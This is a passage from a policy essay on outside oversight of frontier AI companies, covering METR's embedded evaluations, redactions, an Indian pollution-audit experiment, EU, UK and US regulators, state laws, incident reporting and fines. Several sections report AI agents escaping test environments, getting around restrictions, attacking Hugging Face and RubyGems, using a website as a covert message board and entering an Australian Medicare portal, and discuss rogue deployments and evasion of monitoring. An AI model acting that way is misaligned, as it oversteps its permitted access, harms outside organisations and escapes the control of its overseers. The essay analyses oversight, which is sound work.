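No decision about Opus 4.6 appears to have changed. The model was already in public use when METR began its formal review on 6 March. By the time METR published on 8 May, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic still rated the danger from automated research "low", but with noticeably less confidence, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by an outside reader. METR's criticism may have contributed to the change in tone, but so may the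 stronger models.

Anthropic could have vetoed METR's May review. To its credit, it didn't, and it redacted nothing. But METR knew about the veto when it wrote the review, and nobody can tell whether Anthropic would have allowed a harsher verdict to be published.

### Four companies and a silent exit

In early 2026, METR also tried assessing Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. The companies gave it their most capable internal models and unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it very hard to stop. METR expected this to become easier for agents within months.

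METR did not need the companies' approval for its public report, which was an improvement on its earlier arrangements. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. However, each company could remove its own confidential information, and METR mentioned a removal only when it considered the removed material highly relevant to its conclusions.

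A company could also withdraw silently at any time before it approved the use of its information, so readers of the report cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and then left. If eight companies joined such an exercise, four of them had weak safeguards, and two of those four left after seeing their results, readers would see weak safeguards at two of six companies rather than four of eight.

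METR depends on good working relations with companies, and it was unusually frank in acknowledging that this had influenced both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it objected to redactions only when they seemed fairly serious. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies, but it stood by its conclusions.

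The general conclusions are probably reliable, since METR knew that four well-informed companies would read them. But the absence of criticism of a particular company does not amount to praise. The gain in independence was also uneven, because the GPT-5.6 Sol test needed OpenAI's approval even though it came three months after the pilot's assessment period.

### Published conclusions, redacted evidence

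METR had more freedom in a later study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff spent 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, studying internal data and interviewing employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a wide range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

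METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement on the redactions, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. METR's researchers had disagreed about the evidence, and readers who cannot see it have no way to judge which of them was right.

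Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. This is a serious argument, because evidence about what speeds up AI research is useful to rivals for the same reason it is useful to evaluators. But it also means that outsiders are least able to check the evidence where the risk is greatest.

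Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR read the study alongside Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and thought that Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood. Although an outsider could now say publicly that a company appeared to have reached a threshold, the company still decided whether it had.

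### The agreements of autumn 2026

After Dario Amodei promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, Anthropic announced an agreement with the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September and one with METR on 15 October. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Both companies had first sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic became more open during the talks, according to a Reuters report published by CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

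OpenAI had already tried a short version that summer. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to spend three weeks examining its monitoring of agents. They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI but agreed to give the public only a broad summary. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that OpenAI could redact that summary and that the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed the flaws affecting its live safeguards, but they had not verified this.

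The table lists the main terms of the autumn agreements. A dash means the published accounts used for the table do not mention that term.

| Evaluator and company | Access | Duration | Scope | Funding | Redaction | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company laptops, office space and systems much like those of the risk staff | – | Risks, incidents and company practices | METR's own money | Narrow categories; METR can object publicly | Yes, without a veto |
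| Accenture at Anthropic | "Comparable to an employee's", as announced in September | –; spending planned over five years | Attacks on models, alignment, safeguards | Anthropic pays | – | More limited than METR's |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Four months | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | – | Confidential material, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Two reports; limits on what staff say |
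| METR at OpenAI | Versions of a model and records from one training run | – | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run | METR takes no pay | – | – |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests, safety case documents and researchers | Six weeks; perhaps eight more in 2027 | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | – | – | Nothing on models OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models | – | Monitoring and correcting training runs | – | – | Will publish findings, but mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

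METR's agreement with Anthropic is the strongest of these for checking whether a company follows its own rules, because METR is allowed to publish findings about the company's practices as well as its models. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR's researchers as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Not seeing the design could matter if a danger arose from it.

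Anthropic compares the arrangement with that of bank examiners, who represent a regulator and work permanently inside the largest banks. METR can publish a warning but, unlike a regulator, cannot order Anthropic to act on it.

Other evaluators have fewer rights at Anthropic. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. An intermediate group of evaluators would get more information and could publish without approval. Accenture's position is less clear. In September, Anthropic said embedded specialists would be able to watch models being developed and verify that the company kept its commitments, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. In October, it said its partnerships other than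 the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access.

### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's terms

Sam Altman had promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the November terms fell well short of this. She said that conversations with employees are so useful because "they tell you what you're missing", but that only two of the four organisations seemed really able to have them. None, she said, could read Slack, where staff message one another.

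Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI approves in advance a list of employees who may talk to Apollo's staff. Apollo's staff must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. An engineer who takes a concern to Apollo therefore has to expect OpenAI to learn about it. OpenAI announced these terms six weeks after confirming it had dismissed three safety researchers, one over how he had communicated with METR, so a cautious employee might well stay silent.

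Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or a record of the gap to publish that. The rule stops Apollo from publishing rumours, but it also gives OpenAI some control over awkward facts that nobody recorded. Apollo can still report that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

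The assessments are also narrow in scope. Mowshowitz pointed out that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, including an analysis of incidents inside the company, but OpenAI agreed only to the study of one training run. The scope of a second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, had not yet been agreed.

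Explaining OpenAI's terms, a spokesperson said that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that the company expected to deepen these relationships over time. OpenAI also said it had to balance access against security and confidentiality, and AI companies fear that evaluators' staff could take secrets to a rival. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. OpenAI's announcement linked the work to its commitments under the White House accord, as ITPro noted. Those commitments require independent assessments, a more modest promise than Altman's.

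Security is a good reason to issue company laptops and keep some files on the premises, but a weaker reason to control which employees an evaluator may talk to once the company has trusted that evaluator with unreleased models. The short engagements also limit what evaluators can learn. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests, and it expects to learn how the results affect release decisions only in a follow-up that the two organisations hope to hold in 2027. The terms are reasonable for technical studies, but they do not provide the access that Altman promised.

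### Payment and other business

Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1bn in the work over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. iTnews' *Accenture to train 30,000 staff on Anthropic's Claude* reported that the two companies also agreed to train about 30,000 Accenture employees on Claude and to sell joint services to regulated industries. Accenture made a similar training deal with OpenAI. A harsh report on Anthropic could therefore damage a much larger commercial relationship between Anthropic and Accenture, even if Anthropic never mentioned the connection.

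On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter arguing that independent evaluators should not belong to a frontier company, do other significant business with one or accept payment that depends on what they find. Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business. Goodfire's position is more ambiguous. Mowshowitz notes that The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5bn and that Goodfire had declined. He thinks Goodfire's work looks much like an ordinary contract to help OpenAI's researchers. That work may make models safer, but it is not an independent check on OpenAI.

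METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives and is funded by donations. It says it raised around $71m in commitments in the six months to August 2026. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has nevertheless questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Companies also let METR use their models for free, both for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. This is a smaller conflict of interest than Accenture's, but METR could still lose its access, as it acknowledged after the pilot.

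Anthropic said that in the long term, a pooled fund or governments should pay evaluators. A large experiment in another industry suggests how much this could achieve and what else would have to change.

### The audit experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The rules already had safeguards: auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But factories typically paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements.

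Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator. Their sample was all 473 factories that they identified as subject to the audit rules around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A lottery put 233 of the factories under new rules for two years and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

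- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool paid every auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

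Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some factories under the old rules, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports there with actual pollution levels. The auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for fine dust from boilers, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' dust readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

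Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come merely from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Some false reporting remained, and suspiciously many readings still fell just below the limit.

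About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules. If readings followed a bell curve, a fall of that size would move a factory from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest factories, which risked the most from honest reports. The regulator could close a factory or cut off its electricity and water, and it had disconnected about 10% of the factories in the year before the study.

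Because the researchers introduced the new rules together, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues have weaker, non-experimental evidence that the bonus for accuracy helped on its own. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

### Which parts the AI agreements have

| In Gujarat | In the AI agreements |
|---|---|
| A lottery chose each factory's auditor | Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators |
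| A central pool paid a fixed fee | METR uses donations; Anthropic pays Accenture |
| A second team repeated 20% of readings | The announced terms include no routine second check |
| Accurate auditors earned more | The announced terms include no reward for accuracy |
| Auditors' reports went to a regulator that could close the factory | Evaluators report to the company and, within limits, to the public |

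METR comes closest to the Gujarat model, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI pays it and Anthropic cannot veto its findings. But a company can decline to renew an agreement with an evaluator it dislikes. Choosing evaluators at random would reduce that power, though it would work less well for AI than in Gujarat, which had dozens of audit firms. So few organisations can assess a frontier model that a company could cultivate good relations with all of them.

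Having someone recheck a sample of an evaluator's work would be easier to introduce. If an auditor in Gujarat falsified ten readings, and engineers had an independent 20% chance of repeating each one, they had an 89% chance of repeating at least one. An AI company could let a second evaluator recheck one in five of the factual claims in a risk report, including those that rest on redacted evidence. METR made its discovery about Anthropic's survey through this kind of check, by comparing the published sentence with the answers behind it. After METR's study of AI research at Anthropic, a second team could have examined the hidden evidence and told the public whether it agreed with METR.

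Paying evaluators for accuracy is harder, because nobody can check an estimated chance of catastrophe by measuring it again a week later, as an engineer can with dust. Bonuses could still reward accurate claims that someone can test soon, such as how often a filter stops a dangerous request.

Pooled funding, the reform Anthropic favours, matches only one part of the Gujarat system. Duflo and colleagues expected the parts to depend on one another. As long as factories could choose their auditors, an auditor would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even if someone occasionally checked its readings. An AI evaluator that is paid from a pool but needs a company's invitation would have the same reason to be lenient.

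## Regulators, and what they can see, understand and order

The audits in Gujarat had force because the reports went to an official who could close a factory. An AI evaluator's report has similar force only if a public body can compel an AI company to act on it. To use that power well, the body must be able to obtain information, understand it and order a change. Officials with strong legal powers but little expertise may accept a bad safety argument. Experts without legal powers have to rely on persuasion.

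### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand technical documents from providers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Officials can also interview a company's staff during an investigation, as AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported. In serious cases they can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market.

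Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it but Meta has not, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

The office used its powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests for information. One went to developers and covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

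Lawyers differ on how binding these requests were. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". A company need not answer a simple request from the office about an ordinary AI system, although it can be fined for a misleading answer. For general-purpose models, a separate article of the Act lets the Commission require documents, so a company that ignored a request would be taking a legal risk whatever the request was called.

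The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's attacks on outside organisations. The companies had already volunteered documents, which the office judged insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). This is modest evidence that the office can recognise an incomplete answer.

Understanding the answers will be harder. The office has about 125 staff, who also deal with copyright and many other matters. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, thinks that is far too few, as The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reported. The office has appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing, and the Commission is building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

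A right to evaluate a model also doesn't guarantee quick access to it. After American export control orders, the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again.

The Commission claims that its rules have already forced companies to hand over information, but its spokesman declined to give details. There is no public record of a company changing a training or release decision because the AI Office told it to.

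### The British and American testing bodies

The British government set up the UK AI Security Institute in 2023. The institute has more than 100 technical staff and about £66m a year, but no legal power over AI companies. It tests models with the companies' consent, sometimes before release, and had tested more than 30 by the end of 2025.

Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. CAISI is much smaller, with about $10m a year in funding, and it also depends on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these in 2024. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) describes how the British and American bodies share results and sometimes test a model together.

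Both bodies have had some effect on companies' safeguards. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined the flaws with another technique to take control of the agent's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in the company's protections against biological misuse, and some of the reports led to changes. Anthropic reported that government testers had found such a general way around its filters that the company redesigned part of the system.

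These accounts come from the companies, which like to publicise problems they have solved, and they concern faults that were easy to fix. Neither company described a case in which government testers persuaded it to cancel or postpone a release.

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power over companies | Demand documents, test models, order changes, fine, restrict or recall | None | None |
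| Staff | About 125 | More than 100 technical staff | A small team |
| Funding | Part of the Commission's budget | About £66m a year | About $10m a year |
| Access before release | A legal right to evaluate, but a wait of months for Mythos | By agreement | By agreement |
| Recorded effect on companies | Obtained information | Stronger safeguards | Security fixes |

The one real advantage of voluntary access is that engineers may speak more freely to testers who cannot fine their employer. However, government testers, like private evaluators, can lose their access when their findings start to cost the company money.

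During the Biden administration, the US government proposed a rule that would have required companies building the most advanced models to tell the Commerce Department about their safety tests and the security of their models. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes but did not oppose the basic idea. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on.

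Other American officials can compel companies to hand over evidence, but they mostly do so after something has gone wrong. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents. Alabama's attorney general had already subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and 15 states had told the company to preserve its records, as The Next Web reported.

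### State laws and bills in Congress

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the strictest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500m. They must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Every three months, they must send the same office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

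New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 but is stricter in some respects. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, and the maximum fine will be $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. The law creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator, which has long experience of examining companies but no experience of examining AI companies.

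Under California's law, officials learn mainly what a company chooses to write in its framework and what it recognises as an incident. Annual audits, which Illinois's SB 315 will require from 2028, could fill an important gap by checking whether staff followed the framework. But companies will probably release several more major models before the first audit begins.

These laws give officials much less information than the EU's Code of Practice, under which a company must also write a detailed report on how each model complies with the company's framework, and sometimes send it to the AI Office. Winter and Bullock think state governments would struggle to protect and interpret such sensitive material, and would therefore leave detailed reporting to the federal government. Neither California nor New York has created a licence that officials could withhold from a dangerous model.

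Congress had passed no general safety law for frontier models by the November midterms, but several bills are pending. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would go furthest in giving the government information before release. Developers would have to submit advanced models to a testing programme at the Energy Department, and could be fined at least $1m a day for deploying one without taking part. Other lawmakers have proposed requiring a way to shut a model down in an emergency. The federal whistleblower bill is also pending. The president has tried to weaken state regulation, ordering the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

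### An internal model and a law about products

The EU's AI Act is mainly a law about products. Many of its duties depend on whether a company has placed a model on the market, but a model can do harm before its developer sells it.

The attack on Hugging Face was led by a research model that OpenAI had never placed on the market. The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay, but The Next Web noted that this duty may not apply to such a model. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the investigation as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

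Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, argues that the EU AI Act does not apply when a model escapes during testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development, and he thinks it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting a model into service. The European Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares (2026), for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that providers' duties run from the start of a large pre-training run until the model is retired. One official said that the Commission would not police testing itself, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

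The Commission's reading makes more sense as safety policy, because a victim suffers the same harm whether or not the model that attacked them was on the market. But the reading is legally uncertain, and a company facing a large fine would have every reason to challenge it in court. The Commission has an easier argument about the Hugging Face attack, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, also took part. If an attack involved only an internal model, the Commission would have to rely on its disputed reading. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) similarly argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

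The strongest penalties are also poorly suited to internal models, because the AI Office cannot withdraw a model from the market if it was never released. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out to Soares that even when a released model misbehaves, the provider can shut it down and continue with another. Pandit suggests holding companies to the Code of Practice, which commits them to reassess their risks after a serious incident and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable.

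A clearer rule would base the duty to report on the harm and the size of the model, whether or not the model is for sale. California already defines a frontier model by the computing used to train it, so its law can cover a model used only inside the company. But its definition of an incident is narrow. A loss of control generally counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls counts only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent could therefore break into a company's servers without triggering a report.

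### Incidents that companies judge too small to report

Companies also decide for themselves whether an incident is serious. In May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents got around their restrictions and used RubyGems, an online software library. RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*. OpenAI said its agents had only carried out harmless tasks and gathered public information. Independent researchers claimed that the agents had also looked for a security flaw to exploit, but OpenAI could not confirm this.

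A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office but filed no formal report about RubyGems. OpenAI also did not report that its agents had used a German-language website as a message board. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI may be interpreting its reporting duty narrowly, and noted that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

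OpenAI's reading of the law may have been defensible, but the omission still mattered because the RubyGems episode was an early sign that the company's agents could find ways out of their test environments. If companies report only incidents that caused serious harm, a regulator will miss the smaller ones that might have helped it prevent such harm.

The Code of Practice makes it easier for companies to report early. A company must report within two days if it suspects a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If it lacks some of the information, it reports what it knows and records what is missing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. A later report should include related patterns, such as near misses. A short notice of every unauthorised contact with an outside system would extend this approach to cases like RubyGems, and companies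 would not have to decide at once whether the incident was serious.

### The Australian government portal

In August 2026, OpenAI learned that its agents had got into an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The company told the Australian government on 10 September, between ten days and almost six weeks later.

During that time, the portal's operators may not have known about the break-in, and if so they could not investigate it. They needed to know which accounts the agents had used, what the agents had read and whether the agents still had access. OpenAI might reasonably have wanted to check its facts before contacting a foreign government, but it could have sent a warning first and the details later.

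Reporting rules for AI incidents do little to prevent this kind of delay, because they mostly require a company to notify its own regulator. Even if California's 15-day limit had applied, OpenAI would have had to report to an emergency office in Sacramento. The EU's rules require companies to report to the AI Office in Brussels. Ordinary data breach laws usually require notification from the organisation that holds the data, which can report only what it has discovered.

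A separate duty to warn the victim would be simple to write. For example, a company could have 72 hours to send a warning once it has good reason to think that its model has entered someone else's system. The warning would need only the time, the affected system and a contact at the company, so it would reveal few secrets.

### A fine of eleven days' revenue

The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a large company, 3% is the higher figure and equals about eleven days' revenue.

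Whether that deters a company depends on the chance of receiving the fine and on what the company gains by breaking the rule. Suppose a company skips a required safety measure so that it can release a model d days early. The new model adds a share m to its daily revenue, and the chance that regulators detect the violation and impose the maximum fine is q. Measured in days of revenue, the company gains m × d and expects to lose 10.95 × q. The two are equal when

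d = 10.95 × q / m

If skipping the measure saves more days than this, the violation pays.

| Chance of the maximum fine (q) | Model adds 5% to revenue | Model adds 20% to revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 219 days | 55 days |
| 25% | 55 days | 14 days |
| 5% | 11 days | 3 days |

If a fine were certain, it would therefore deter most companies from skipping a safeguard to save a few weeks. With only a 5% chance of a fine, a company whose model would add 20% to its revenue would gain from skipping the safeguard even to save four days.

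The formula exaggerates the company's gain in some respects. It counts revenue instead of profit and leaves out lawsuits and lost customers. A company could also release the model on time elsewhere and delay it only in the EU. If a fifth of its revenue came from the EU, breaking the rule would bring in only a fifth as much, while the fine would still depend on worldwide turnover. But regulators may not impose a fine until years after the release, and they rarely impose the maximum for a first violation.

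The chance of detection is probably low now. Independent researchers, not OpenAI or a regulator, revealed the RubyGems incident. According to Bot Mutiny, the scientific experts who advise the Commission warned that many incidents may go unreported. Better detection would also cost honest companies less than larger fines would, since it raises the expected penalty only for companies that break the rules.

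State fines are far smaller. A company with $40bn in annual revenue takes in enough to pay California's maximum fine in about 13 minutes, and New York's in about 39. The EU's maximum for the same company would be $1.2bn. In the earlier example of a release worth $1bn, that fine would deter the company only if the chance of receiving it was above 83%.

An order to restrict a model can cost a company much more. If a company earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU and the AI Office kept all its models off the market there for 90 days, it would lose 18 days' worth of total revenue. The order would also take effect while the danger still existed.

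Political pressure may make officials reluctant to use these powers. After the Commission announced an €890m fine against Google under a different law in July 2026, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI argued that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years, and wanted the office to act early against the few companies with the most capable models. If companies believe the EU will never impose a large fine, q is close to zero whatever fines the law allows.

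### Random inspections in California

California's workplace safety agency has provided unusually good evidence that a regulator's visits can reduce harm. It inspected some workplaces in hazardous industries at random, so researchers could compare them with similar workplaces that the agency could equally have chosen.

*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 matched ones that were eligible but not inspected. The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries afterwards, and their injury costs fell by 26%. The study found no evidence that inspections reduced employment or sales or made firms more likely to close.

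A workplace that would have had ten injuries had about nine after an inspection. The effect is moderate, but it came from an ordinary visit by an official who could identify a hazard and order the employer to fix it. The study may understate the value of having inspectors at all, because the uninspected firms knew they could be next and may already have been more careful than firms with no regulator.

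The result does not transfer directly to AI. Workplace inspectors look for known hazards such as unguarded machines, and injuries are common enough to count. AI catastrophes have never happened, so nobody can measure a 9.4% fall in them. However, a regulator could count more frequent problems, such as gaps in monitoring or AI agents reaching the internet without permission.

The random choice of workplaces is also worth copying. The AI Office's questions about the summer's attacks followed incidents the companies had disclosed, so a company that failed to notice an attack would not have had to explain it. An inspector could instead pick several training runs at random each quarter and examine their logs. There are too few frontier companies for a good experiment comparing inspected companies with uninspected ones, but selecting runs at random would still prevent a company from preparing only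 those it expected an official to see.

### Expertise, pay and jobs in industry

A workplace inspector can learn to recognise an unguarded machine in weeks, but judging whether a model hid its abilities during a test takes rare expertise. AI companies pay much more for that expertise than governments do. The UK institute has advertised salaries of up to about £145,000 (roughly $190,000), which is generous for the British government but only about a third of the median pay that Anthropic engineers report.

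People also move between regulators and companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute that became CAISI, joined Anthropic in 2025. The British institute recruited its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind. Without such moves, governments would have far fewer people who understand how frontier companies work.

Regulators risk capture, in which their decisions come to favour the industry they oversee. An official who hopes for a job at an AI company may avoid offending it, but may also attract employers by being tough and well informed. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) studied lawyers at the American financial markets regulator. Those who later joined law firms that defended clients against the regulator had, on average, pursued their cases more aggressively than their colleagues. This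 is mildly reassuring, but many law firms compete for such lawyers, whereas an AI safety official may have only a few likely employers, all of which they have overseen.

A waiting period before officials can join a company they have assessed would reduce the conflict of interest, but it would also make government jobs less attractive. Higher pay would help with both problems. Winter and Bullock argue that the cost should hardly matter, because even a small improvement in how governments handle such an important technology would justify large public spending. A hundred extra specialists at $500,000 each would cost $50m a year, which is little compared with the EU's maximum fine for one large company.

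### When a regulator knows too little

Giving a regulator stronger powers does not necessarily improve its decisions. Winter and Bullock warn that an unprepared government might harm the industry without protecting the public. They cite California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100m to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6m.

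Winter and Bullock therefore want governments to hold off on heavy regulation for now, and instead gather information, hire experts and prepare flexible powers. Laws would first require companies to publish safety policies and report sensitive details privately, and auditors would later check the companies' claims. Winter and Bullock wrote this in April 2026, before the Hugging Face attack made the drawbacks of waiting easier to see.

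A poorly informed regulator can be worse than none. In a simplified example, companies want to release 100 models, five of which would each cause $10bn of harm, so the total harm with no regulator is $50bn. Stopping a safe model costs society $1bn. A well-informed regulator stops 90% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones, while a poorly informed one stops 60% of the dangerous models and 40% of the safe ones.

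The poorly informed regulator lets through two dangerous models, which cause $20bn of harm, and stops 38 safe ones at a cost of $38bn. The total loss of $58bn is greater than the loss with no regulator. But the result changes if the possible harm is greater or the regulator's orders cost less.

| Regulator | Harm $10bn, wrongful stop $1bn | Harm $100bn, wrongful stop $1bn | Harm $10bn, wrongful pause $0.1bn |
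|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50bn | $500bn | $50bn |
| Poorly informed | $58bn | $238bn | $24bn |
| Well informed | $10bn | $55bn | $5bn |

People who expect AI to cause at most moderate harm therefore have good reason to fear an ignorant regulator, while those who think a catastrophe is plausible may prefer even a clumsy regulator to none. The last column is useful to both groups because it shows that a regulator can make many mistakes and still do good if its orders can be reversed with little loss. This assumes that a short pause gives people enough time to find the danger, which it may not.

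A regulator that is still learning should therefore begin with limited, temporary orders. One that Pandit suggests would suit the incidents of 2026. Officials could require a company to keep its agents off the internet until it has fixed the safety problem. If the order proved unnecessary, it would delay some training and testing. Such an order after the RubyGems incident in May might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, if OpenAI could enforce the restriction on its agents.

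## Delegated oversight and industry self-regulation

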